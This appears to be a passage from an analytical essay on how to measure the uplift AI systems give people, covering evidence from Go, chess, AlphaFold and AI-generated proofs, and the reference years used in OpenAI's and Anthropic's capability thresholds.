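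The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. The first move in a game to depart from every earlier game on record improved by about 1.1 points, so the gap between such moves and others shrank from 0.6 points to about 0.1. These gains are small per move, but Shin and colleagues scored about 30 moves per player in each game.

The players had apparently learned something more general than a list of the programs' usual moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by that point, and so had replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

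Professionals' scores were flat for a long time before 2016, which makes it fairly believable that they would have improved little afterward without AI. The data can't separate the ideas players took from the programs' games from the practice they got by training with the programs at home. If every Go program disappeared, the ideas would remain, but a new generation would have to train without the programs. Players have also likely learned from KataGo, which is used to score their moves, so the scores may partly reward them for adopting its preferences.

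AlphaGo's ideas were visible in its games, but other systems' ideas may stay hidden until someone extracts them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished its preferred line of play from worse lines. They kept patterns that helped another AI network learn and were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

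Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to put the bishop on the same square, using the first to provoke a pawn into advancing. This weakened the enemy king's defense and made it worth giving up the queen several moves later.

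| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% correct to 47%, where "correct" means agreeing with AlphaZero. They improved on 8 of the 13 patterns and got worse on 2. This is weak evidence that they learned the particular ideas, because no comparison group practiced on ordinary puzzles and, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the solutions may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A control would fix that, and it would be feasible even with so few willing players, because each could study the solutions for some patterns and not for others.

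The chess experiment also complicates the distinction between tool and knowledge, because how much remains after a system is removed depends on how much people have extracted by then. If DeepMind had deleted AlphaZero before anyone looked inside it, these patterns would have been lost, except for whatever people could learn from its published games.

### A database that outlives the program

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take years. DeepMind and a European research institute put predictions for more than 200 million proteins into a free database, where anyone can look them up without running AlphaFold 2.

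If AlphaFold 2 disappeared today, a biologist whose protein is in the database would lose almost nothing, but one designing a new protein would lose a lot because there is no entry to look up. A trial that removed the program but kept the database could therefore find almost no uplift or a very large one, depending on which proteins the researchers chose. Researchers need to specify whether the control group keeps the 200 million stored predictions, but they don't need to settle whether those predictions are a tool or a body of knowledge.

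Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tried to measure AlphaFold 2's effect on research. They traced citations through 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with a broad baseline of other structural biologists. They matched researchers on their earlier records so that differences in prior success would not skew the comparison. They also made the same comparison for scientists who had built on other recent advances in the field.

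Scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% above the baseline, a bigger difference than for the other advances. They published only 2.5% more papers, and their laboratories 5.1% more, about the same as for the other advances. This similarity makes it hard to rule out that scientists who quickly take up any new method were about to publish more anyway. The difference in structures is harder to explain this way.

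The baseline scientists also work in a world that has AlphaFold 2. They can look up a protein's shape without citing anyone, or build on a colleague's result that depended on the AlphaFold database. This help raises the baseline and makes the measured effect too small. Competition could make the effect too large, if AlphaFold's users beat the baseline scientists to grants or interesting proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson address part of the problem by also tracing indirect citations, which links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2. However, a paper that cites a paper that cites AlphaFold 2 may have depended on it very little.

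Their headline figures also don't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the knowledge. They trace citations from three papers, including the one that describes the program and the one that describes the database, and they count a scientist as building on AlphaFold 2 whichever of them she cites.

### Proofs that people can build on

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it withdrew three of the manuscripts soon after posting them. Mathematicians outside OpenAI can't use the model, so for them the tool effect is zero. Any benefit they get comes from the proofs, which would still be available if OpenAI deleted the model.

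Mathematicians have built on one such proof from earlier in the year. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, simplifies the proof and gives a value for δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

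Also in May, one of the nine sharpened every step of the argument and raised δ much further, to 0.014 (Sawin, 2026, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*). Later that month Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, noted a surge of interest in the problem and tried, so far without success, to lower the known upper bound of n^(4/3). A mathematician who wants to continue this work needs the published argument and a good knowledge of number theory, but not the model.

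For *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups of October manuscripts for techniques that might be useful elsewhere. One lemma, from a paper on the size of logical circuits three layers deep, led to a similar result for circuits of any fixed depth of three or more. This shows that the manuscripts contain reusable ideas, but not that people can find them unaided, because Xie had an AI model do the initial reading of each group.

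Reading the proofs is an obstacle. In September the same OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians accept the result because a computer has checked a version of the proof, but they have struggled with the 166-page paper. "As of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Many of the October papers are over 100 pages long, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out what is in them.

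A published method that nobody can follow wouldn't help the programmer, and her chance without AI would stay at 25%. A programmer with the rival model could ask it to read the paper for her. So until people understand the proofs, publishing them may widen the gap between mathematicians who use AI and those who don't. The gap should narrow again once somebody writes a clear account.

People can learn whether a conjecture is true even from a proof nobody can read. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. His first hint for Erdős's problem is to look for a counterexample. That hint is only one bit of information, but Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Someone who knew only that it was false would have started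 in a much better position than he did.

Learning an answer is less useful when everyone expected it. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Physicists already assumed that the theory was sound, so for now other people have learned little except that a proof exists.

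### What others would have found anyway

The 25% row assumes that nobody would have found the method by now without AI, but somebody might have. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He held that many discoveries appear to have one discoverer only because others gave up when they saw the result in print.

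Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared these numbers with an imaginary orchard where a thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, no one reaches for 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, two for each of 184, three for each of 61, and more for each of the remaining 19, which is close to Merton and Barber's pattern. If one man leaves the orchard, the chance that someone else is holding his apple is about 63%.

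If science worked like this, losing any one discoverer would matter less than people tend to think. But the orchard is only a model that happens to fit. Real discoveries are not equally easy to reach, two scientists on such a list may have found different things, and people who were about to make a discovery when someone else published it usually leave no record. An average over famous cases is also weak evidence of whether anyone was close to a particular method for speeding up code.

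The unit distance problem shows how hard it is to judge even one case with experts available. Erdős's conjecture stood for 80 years, which suggests a low chance of a disproof in any given year. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for as long as they spent studying the AI's. She adds that there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom lists what one mathematician would have needed:

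- to spend serious time on the problem
- to try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed
- to think it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number systems
- to know the relevant part of number theory well enough to finish

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample of roughly this kind and thought of the crucial step, but he found it too daunting to pursue.

These views are compatible if we separate the chance that the right people try from the chance that they succeed. Suppose that each year there was a 2% chance that a suitable group would look for a counterexample, and an 80% chance that it would find one if it looked. The yearly chance of a disproof would be 1.6% and the expected wait more than 60 years, even though the problem was within human reach. In that case, the AI would have contributed mostly attention. Daniel Litt makes a similar point about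 AI's work through whole lists of problems, which has greatly increased the attention mathematical questions get.

Another AI would probably have found the disproof soon. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without internet access, the system independently arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers chose the problem knowing that an AI had solved it, so this was not quite a fresh discovery. It is still good evidence that the disproof would not have taken decades more in a world that lacked only OpenAI's model, but it is not evidence about a world with no AI.

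The race was much closer for Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were approaching a solution, and Martin Hairer, a prominent mathematician, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next of the great prize problems to fall. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that two of those problems had been solved. It set about 10,000 AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge might have finished within weeks or months, but they were also using AI, including OpenAI's chatbot, so a proof would presumably have taken longer without any AI.

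The two attempts also affected each other. OpenAI says the rumors inspired its effort. Buckmaster believes the company knew more about his approach than it has admitted, though OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Unlike the men in Price's orchard, scientists can see where others are reaching, so a near-simultaneous discovery may be a poor guide to what would have happened if one side had never started.

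### A discovery brought forward

If others would have found the method eventually, X's contribution was to make it available earlier. Suppose that without X, somebody else would have had a 20% chance each year of finding and publishing it. The expected wait would then be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years. After t years the method would still be missing with probability 0.8^t, so the expected benefit of X's discovery to a programmer without AI is 15 × 0.8^t points. The benefit shrinks over time because it becomes more likely that she would have had the method anyway.

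| Years since X's discovery | 5% yearly chance | 20% yearly chance | 50% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 points | 12 points | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 1.6 points | Under 0.1 points |
| Expected wait | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

If there is a 20% chance each year that someone else would have discovered the method without X, the total effect of X after five years is about 25 points instead of 35, with 20 from the tool and 4.9 from the method. If 1,000 programmers without AI attempt such a task every month, the method gives them 1,800 extra successes a year. About five years' worth of these, or 9,000, are due to X. People may go on using the method for a century, but most of that use would have happened without X.

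The yearly chance of discovery depends on what else is missing from the imagined world. If only X had never existed, the rival's makers and other AI companies would still have been searching, so 50% might be reasonable. If nobody had built AI models at all, it might be 5%. X would then have brought the discovery forward by two years in the first case and 20 in the second.

When the yearly chance is uncertain, the expected wait is found by averaging the possible waits, not the possible chances. If 5% and 50% seem equally likely, the expected wait is 11 years, halfway between 20 and 2. Using the average chance of 27.5% gives only 3.6 years, because it gives too little weight to the possibility that the method would have taken decades. Both calculations also assume that the chance stays constant, though better tools would probably raise it over time.

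The calculation also treats the method as an isolated discovery. Sawin's improvement appeared in the same month as the disproof it was based on, so if the disproof had come ten years later, the improvement would have come at least ten years later too. But an early answer can stop people from working on a problem when they might have found other things along the way. In an open letter reported by Hindustan Times, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, warned that AI companies could close down lines of inquiry too early by using open problems to test their models. A full account of X's effect on knowledge would subtract whatever its discoveries prevented, which is unknown.

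Researchers could measure the 15 points by teaching the method to a random half of a group who had never heard of it, but they have no comparable way to measure the yearly chance of rediscovery. Once a result is public, everyone else who was looking for it stops, so no one can observe how long the next person would have taken. Researchers can test AI models that finished training before the discovery, but that gives a rate for AI, not for people. The secret Yang–Mills proof comes closer to a natural experiment, since anyone who proves the same result before its release will have done so without seeing it. But they will know that a proof exists, and many people who might have looked for one may decide not to.

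## Setting the comparison at a reference year

The main proposed remedy for the baseline problem is to choose a reference year, such as 2021, and compare today's results with what people could do using that year's tools, and sometimes its knowledge. There are records of what people could do in 2021, but nobody can observe a 2026 in which AI models never existed. Measured against 2021, X is worth 40 points to the programmer. This figure includes the benefit of the method X discovered, and it doesn't depend on which other models are on the market. The rival is worth 35 points by the same measure, so both models would exceed a safety threshold of 10 points, no matter which came out first.

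### Experts with the AI of January 2023

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, rates AI systems by how much they speed up an AI company's staff. A system accelerates research labor Y times if it helps the company develop more powerful AI as much as making all its employees work Y times faster would. These faster employees have only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and GPT-4 had not come out. The company using the new system may spend as much on running it as on salaries, and has a reasonable time, such as six months, to learn to use it.

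Faster labor speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt guesses that 40% of progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels about a quarter of the extra software progress. If labor runs three times as fast, overall progress runs at 0.4 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 0.6 = 1.6 times its old pace. On these assumptions, labor would have to run about 4.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. These are rough guesses from late 2024, but they show why a company has to state whether it is measuring the speed of labor or the pace of overall progress.

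Greenblatt uses the same date to define AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The experts in the comparison again have only the AI of January 2023, mainly because comparing AI with experts who have the latest models could mean comparing it with itself. If an expert copies all her answers from the AI being tested, she will always do as well as it does, so it can never beat her, however much it improves. Even experts who still think for themselves will get more and more help from AI, so a future model might be far better than anyone working today but only match the experts of its own time. To predict when it would beat them, a forecaster would also have to predict how good they will be. These are good reasons for setting a date, but any date before experts could sensibly defer to AI would work equally well.

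AI 2027 uses a later date. To estimate how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, its forecasters ask how many weeks of work with "no post-2024 AIs" would achieve as much as one week with them. If it would take five weeks, the multiplier is five. But the definition also describes the slower project as barred from using any AI. The two baselines are equivalent only if AI from 2024 and earlier gave no help.

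### Dates in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021 as a reference year in two places. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The framework also tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, nobody could cause the harm with existing tools, for example those of 2021, without access to the most advanced AI.

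OpenAI's reference year for AI research is 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. This faster pace must last several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

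OpenAI was still applying this framework in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It repeats the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, but the part on losing control of AI, which includes self-improvement, has no reference year.

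In February, Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to set a threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, it removed the years. The company would now consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic explained that it meant the April change as a clarification, because readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the pace of progress.

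In July, Anthropic added a second comparison to the test of doubled progress. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has observed without significant AI contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example of baseline progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, for a factor of 81. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to a factor of 3, but AI research tools keep it at 9. This satisfies that part of the April test, because AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but it fails the July test, because the pace is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic made the change because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply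 continue.

Anthropic started with a past period, moved to an imagined present without AI, and now requires the pace to be double both. The current text has no dates, but someone still has to decide which past years had no "significant" AI contributions. That decision sets a reference period and could matter a great deal. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in mid-July. Measurement alone may not settle such disputes, because the earlier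 estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving has an interval that extends from well below a doubling to well above it.

Anthropic does use a reference year in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, revised in May. The threshold concerns models that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

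### Comparing with a past rate of progress

Anthropic's February wording and OpenAI's Critical threshold compare the present pace of AI progress with the pace during a past period, so nobody has to work with old tools or imagine doing so. The pilot forecasting survey mentioned earlier, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, used the same period as Anthropic, 2018 to 2024. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that progress would run at three times that period's pace for two years before 2029. Ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave a median of 8%. When told to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups gave similar medians of 20.5% and 18%.

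With so few people, the medians are unreliable, and METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted the definition differently. The harder problem is measuring progress in the same units in both periods. METR measured progress in effective compute, which requires deciding when two models are equally capable. No single benchmark works for both a weak model and a much stronger one, so METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. That value depends on prices and on which tasks people want done, and both change over six years.

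A past pace also reflects how quickly budgets, staff and computing power were growing at the time. A company could double its pace by buying far more chips, with no contribution from AI. Under METR's question, that would count as acceleration, although both groups of forecasters thought a large speedup in physical computing power unlikely. Anthropic's test excludes this case by requiring that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and OpenAI's test excludes it by requiring that the model cause the improvement. So both companies still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

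*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that nobody can measure OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or say how many months "several" is. It also calls the threshold too permissive. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before meeting this condition, though the separate test for a superhuman research scientist might stop it sooner. The paper proposes halting instead when models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person two months. This would be easier to check and doesn't require a past rate of progress. However, it does require measuring how long people take, and those people also work with the tools of a particular year.

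### What the date holds still

A date can freeze several things:

- the tools people have, either all of them or only the AI
- public knowledge, such as the method X discovered
- people's skills and habits
- prices, including wages and the cost of computing power
- the mix of tasks that people do

Most definitions set only some conditions to the reference year, and the choice of which ones can change the uplift as much as the date does. In the running example, the programmer has a 20% chance with the tools and knowledge of 2021. Suppose instead that she has the tools of 2021 but can read today's web. If the published method still adds 15 points, her chance is 35%, and the uplift of X is 25 points instead of 40. If only her AI tools go back to 2021, she is in much the same position as today's programmer with no AI model, so her chance is 40% and the uplift is 20 points.

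The table shows how each definition applies to the programmer, assuming that X made its discovery after all the dates and that the AI models of those years would not have helped her.

| Definition | Tools | Knowledge | Skills | Prices | Tasks | Uplift of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, January 2023 | AI only | Open | Open | Open | Open, later narrowed | 20 points |
| AI 2027, 2024 | AI only | Open | Open | Open | Open | 20 points |
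| OpenAI on weapons, 2021 | All | Unclear | Open | Open | Set by the threat | 25 or 40 points |
| Anthropic on novel weapons, 2023 | AI only | Unclear | Open | Open | Set by the threat | 20 or 35 points |
| OpenAI on research, 2024 | Probably all | Unclear | Unclear | Open | Unclear | Not a matter of points |

OpenAI's 2021 wording leaves it unclear which knowledge is available, because a search engine is a tool, and one that returned only the pages of 2021 would be a different tool from today's. Anthropic's footnote refers to a "world" with only the models of 2023. If only one team loses access to newer models, that team can still read about the method. If nobody ever had newer models, the method is missing too, unless people found it themselves. With the method missing, the uplift is 35 points.

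OpenAI's phrase about its researchers' 2024 baseline has at least two possible meanings. It could mean what those people achieved in 2024, with the skills, knowledge and tasks they had that year, or what they would achieve today with 2024 tools. On the first reading, a researcher who was still a student in 2024 has a very low baseline.

None of these definitions clearly holds people's skills at their reference-year level, though one of Greenblatt's aims is to avoid comparing AI with people whom AI has changed. If years of using X have lowered the programmer's unaided chance of success by 5 percentage points, she may have only a 15% chance today with the tools and knowledge of 2021, and the uplift becomes 45 points.

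Some AI tools were already available in 2021, including GPT-3, an early version of GitHub Copilot and AlphaFold 2. A comparison group with no AI is therefore a weaker baseline than the one OpenAI's wording describes, and the difference could matter for a task in biology.

### When prices move

Greenblatt first required AI that beats top experts to cost at most half as much as they do, then noticed that AI could fail this test just because prices changed. Suppose AI does an hour of expert work for $50, while an expert charges $200. Experts then lose customers and cut their rates to $120, and growing demand for computing power raises the AI's cost to $80. The AI now costs two-thirds as much as the expert and fails the test, although it is as capable as before and more people use it.

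He relaxed the requirement so that AI only has to be within a factor of five of the human cost. As an alternative, he suggested keeping the original test but using the wages and computing prices one would expect if AI were not automating work, for example by extending earlier trends. Unlike a fixed list of January 2023 prices, an extended trend accounts for computing power getting cheaper for other reasons. The trend is a guess about a world without automation, but prices in that world are probably easier to guess than what people there would have discovered.

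Prices also affect Greenblatt's main definition, because the budget for running AI equals the total salary bill. If the price of computing power halves, the same budget buys twice as much help from the same model, and the measured acceleration goes up even though the model hasn't improved. That is reasonable for predicting how fast companies will progress, but awkward for describing the model's abilities.

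### Old weights and new tasks

A changing mix of tasks poses the same kind of problem as a changing mix of purchases, which statisticians have dealt with for well over a century. A simple price index tracks the cost of the goods people bought in a base year, weighted by the quantities they bought then. If beef becomes expensive and people switch to chicken, the index still includes the old amount of beef, so it overstates the rise in the cost of living. A product that nobody sold in the base year has no weight.

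A trial that gave programmers only the tasks of 2021 would understate the benefit of AI. It would leave out work that hardly existed then, such as supervising AI agents, and miss the benefit of switching to the tasks AI does best. In METR's example of the engineer, the gain on old tasks was too low an estimate for the same reason.

The opposite mistake is to value today's tasks by the time they once took. The United States used to calculate growth in real output by valuing each year's production at the prices of a fixed base year. Computers had once been expensive, so an early base year gave a huge value to the cheap computers of the 1990s. The economist Karl Whelan calculated in 2000 that the American economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, and by 37.4% at 1970 prices. The programmer who said that X made her 3.9 times as fast made the same mistake when she valued her website by the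 hours it would once have taken.

Choosing a reference year for tools doesn't settle which tasks to count or how much each is worth. This is a problem for any definition that covers a researcher's whole job, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds largely avoid it because the threat determines the task.

Since 1996 the official American figures for real GDP have used weights that change every year. Statisticians compare each year with the one before, using prices from both, and multiply the results into a chain. Researchers could build a similar chain for AI by comparing each year's tools with the previous year's on current tasks. METR's pilot, in which people with Claude Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, could be one link, although it used only one task. Researchers wouldn't need to return to the tools of 2021, but errors in the links would accumulate,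 and a missing year would break the chain.

### Progress that has nothing to do with AI

In the running example, suppose that 5 of the 40 points gained since 2021 came from faster computers, better software libraries and clearer documentation, none of it due to AI. A programmer in a world without AI would have had these improvements too. AI therefore accounts for only 35 points, but a comparison with 2021 attributes all 40 to X.

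The error grows over time. If ordinary progress adds another 5 points over the next five years, with or without AI, the programmer will reach 65% with X. Her uplift over 2021 will be 45 points even if X hasn't changed. X would then cross a safety threshold of 42 points because libraries improved.

Freezing only the AI tools avoids counting ordinary progress as uplift, because the comparison group keeps the faster computers and better libraries. But the group also keeps the method that X discovered, so the measured uplift is 20 points and leaves out the 15 that came from the discovery. Freezing everything gives 40 points, because it includes 5 points of ordinary progress. Neither choice gives the correct uplift of 35, because the reference year does not separate what AI discovered from what people discovered over the same period.

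To correct the figure of 40, a researcher would have to estimate the 5 points of ordinary progress separately. She would struggle to do this by looking at how fast similar work improved in fields AI hasn't affected, because AI is now part of most technical work and may have helped write the libraries too. The correction is easiest for a recent reference year, since little else will have changed, and for a task where progress was slow and steady before AI, as in professional Go.

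### Models that help to train other models

A commenter under Greenblatt's post raised a problem with limiting a company to the AI of January 2023. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies train them partly by using other AI models to generate training data and evaluate answers. A company that couldn't use earlier models in training might not have built equally good reasoning models on the same budget, even with staff who worked twice as fast. The whole approach might have failed. By Greenblatt's definition, the model that helped to train the first reasoning models might then already have been worth more than doubling the speed of the staff, though the definition wasn't meant to capture that kind of help.

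Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees would otherwise or typically do. Some uses of AI to produce training data qualify, because employees would have written the data themselves. Others don't, such as training a model by trial and error on its own attempts, which literally uses AI to generate data but doesn't replace employees' work. He acknowledged that this makes the definition less precise. He also offered a narrower version that counts only research engineering, in which a system is rated X if it is as useful as making the company's research engineers X times as productive. Ordinary uplift trials could in principle measure that, though he thought it would be less meaningful in the long run.

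The commenter answered that the narrower definition could fail in the opposite direction. An AI system might be mediocre at the work people typically do, and so count as less than a twofold acceleration, but be extremely good at mass-producing the practice environments in which other models learn. If those environments were valuable enough, the system could set off very rapid progress while scoring low. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term.

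A definition limited to tasks that people already do also has the base-year problem, because it gives no weight to tasks that only AI can do at scale, and those may matter most for a forecast of rapid progress. The exchange ended with a suggestion to count a system if it doubles the speed of human work, or if AI progress as a whole is more than 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's policy now similarly has one test for replacing researchers and another for the pace of progress. The second test covers systems that the first misses, but applying it requires an estimate of the pace without AI.

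The commenter's question also shows that a cutoff date for AI tools doesn't settle what happens to their output. A company that gives up all its newer models might keep the training data they wrote, and that data could be worth more than the models. As with the AlphaFold database, whoever designs the comparison has to decide whether the comparison group keeps it.

### Remembering the tools of 2022

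If researchers don't run a trial with old tools, they have to ask people to imagine using them. In late 2024 AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, asked four researchers who worked on leading AI models how much faster AI was making algorithmic progress than if they had only AI from 2022 or earlier. The median answer was 1.15 times as fast.

Someone later asked Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the takeoff forecast, why the baseline was a recent date rather than "no AI help", since AI Futures thought the early models had been nearly useless anyway. The questioner worried that readers would assume the figures were relative to no AI at all. Lifland replied that people would find it harder to compare their work with a time further in the past, and that something close to the present is the easiest starting point for thinking about future speedups. A recent baseline was also slightly more convenient to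 use in the forecasting model.

Lifland's argument is reasonable for a survey in 2024, when everyone could remember 2022. Memories of that year are less reliable now, and some researchers have never done the job without a capable AI model. A later date would help them, but it would leave out whatever AI had already contributed by then. If people keep moving the date forward, small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

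AI Futures itself used several reference years. The survey used 2022, a display on the AI 2027 website used 2023, and the takeoff forecast included the AI of 2024 in its baseline. The choice makes little difference to large multipliers. If AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.15 by the end of 2024 and newer models multiply that by 5, the total speedup since 2022 is 5.75. But the choice could matter near a threshold such as a doubling, because a speedup of 1.8 relative to 2024 is about 2.07 relative to 2022.

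Bigger errors may come from people misunderstanding the question. The website gave a speedup of only 1.05 times for December 2024, well below the survey's 1.15. Lifland thought the later reference year explained part of the gap, but also that the researchers had overestimated how much faster labor speeds up progress. Judging by their other answers, at least two of the four respondents had not understood the difference between faster labor and faster progress, which is enough to make the median unreliable whatever the reference year.

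Forecasts can depend heavily on such numbers. In December, AI Futures (2025) published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups from AI before full automation. AI Futures noted that many researchers said AI was accelerating their work, but that the size of the effect was unclear.

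## Rebuilding the conditions of an earlier year

A policy can easily name 2021 as its reference year, but someone then has to find out how well people did, or would do, with that year's tools. The running example uses an invented figure of 20%. For a real task, a researcher can look for results from the time or have people today use the old tools. If the reference date is very recent, she can test people who don't have the new system yet. She can also choose a test that depends less on knowing how well people do without the new system.

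### Comparison groups from the records

Old results are the easiest baseline to obtain. When medical researchers give a new treatment to all their patients and compare them with patients from earlier years, they call the earlier patients historical controls. Nobody has to go without the treatment, which would suit AI trials now that many people refuse to work without AI. But the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime look like effects of the treatment.

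Suppose a software company had 100 programmers attempt the one-day task in 2021, and 20 of them met the target. In 2026 it tests an add-on that only changes the colors of the code editor. It gives the add-on to 100 programmers, forbids AI models, and sees 40 succeed. Programmers without AI now succeed 40% of the time even without the add-on, mostly because of the method that X discovered. But a comparison with the 2021 records would make the add-on seem to have doubled the success rate, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only about twice in a thousand trials. If the company had instead given the add-on to a random half of its programmers in 2026, about 40% of each half would have succeeded.

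Sacks and colleagues (1982), in *Randomized Versus Historical Controls*, compared trials of six medical treatments that researchers had tested with both kinds of control. The new treatment came out better in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%). Treated patients did about equally well in both sets of trials, so the difference arose because the historical controls did worse than the randomized ones. Adjusting for patients' known risk factors changed little, which is a reason to doubt that adjusting for years of experience would make an earlier group of programmers a fair comparison.

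Moroz, Wilson and colleagues looked for the same bias in childhood cancer trials in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (2014). Before a randomized trial starts, its planners state how well they expect the comparison group to do. Moroz and colleagues treated that expectation as the figure a study with historical controls would have used. The real comparison group did better than expected in 34 of 47 cases, and the average difference overall was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0). New treatments had a median advantage of 6.5 points over the expected figures but 2.0 points over the actual comparison groups.

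Subtracting 3.8 points would not correct the result of an individual study, since the errors ranged from 23 points in one direction to 34 in the other. Planners' expectations also only roughly approximate carefully chosen historical controls, so the true bias may be smaller.

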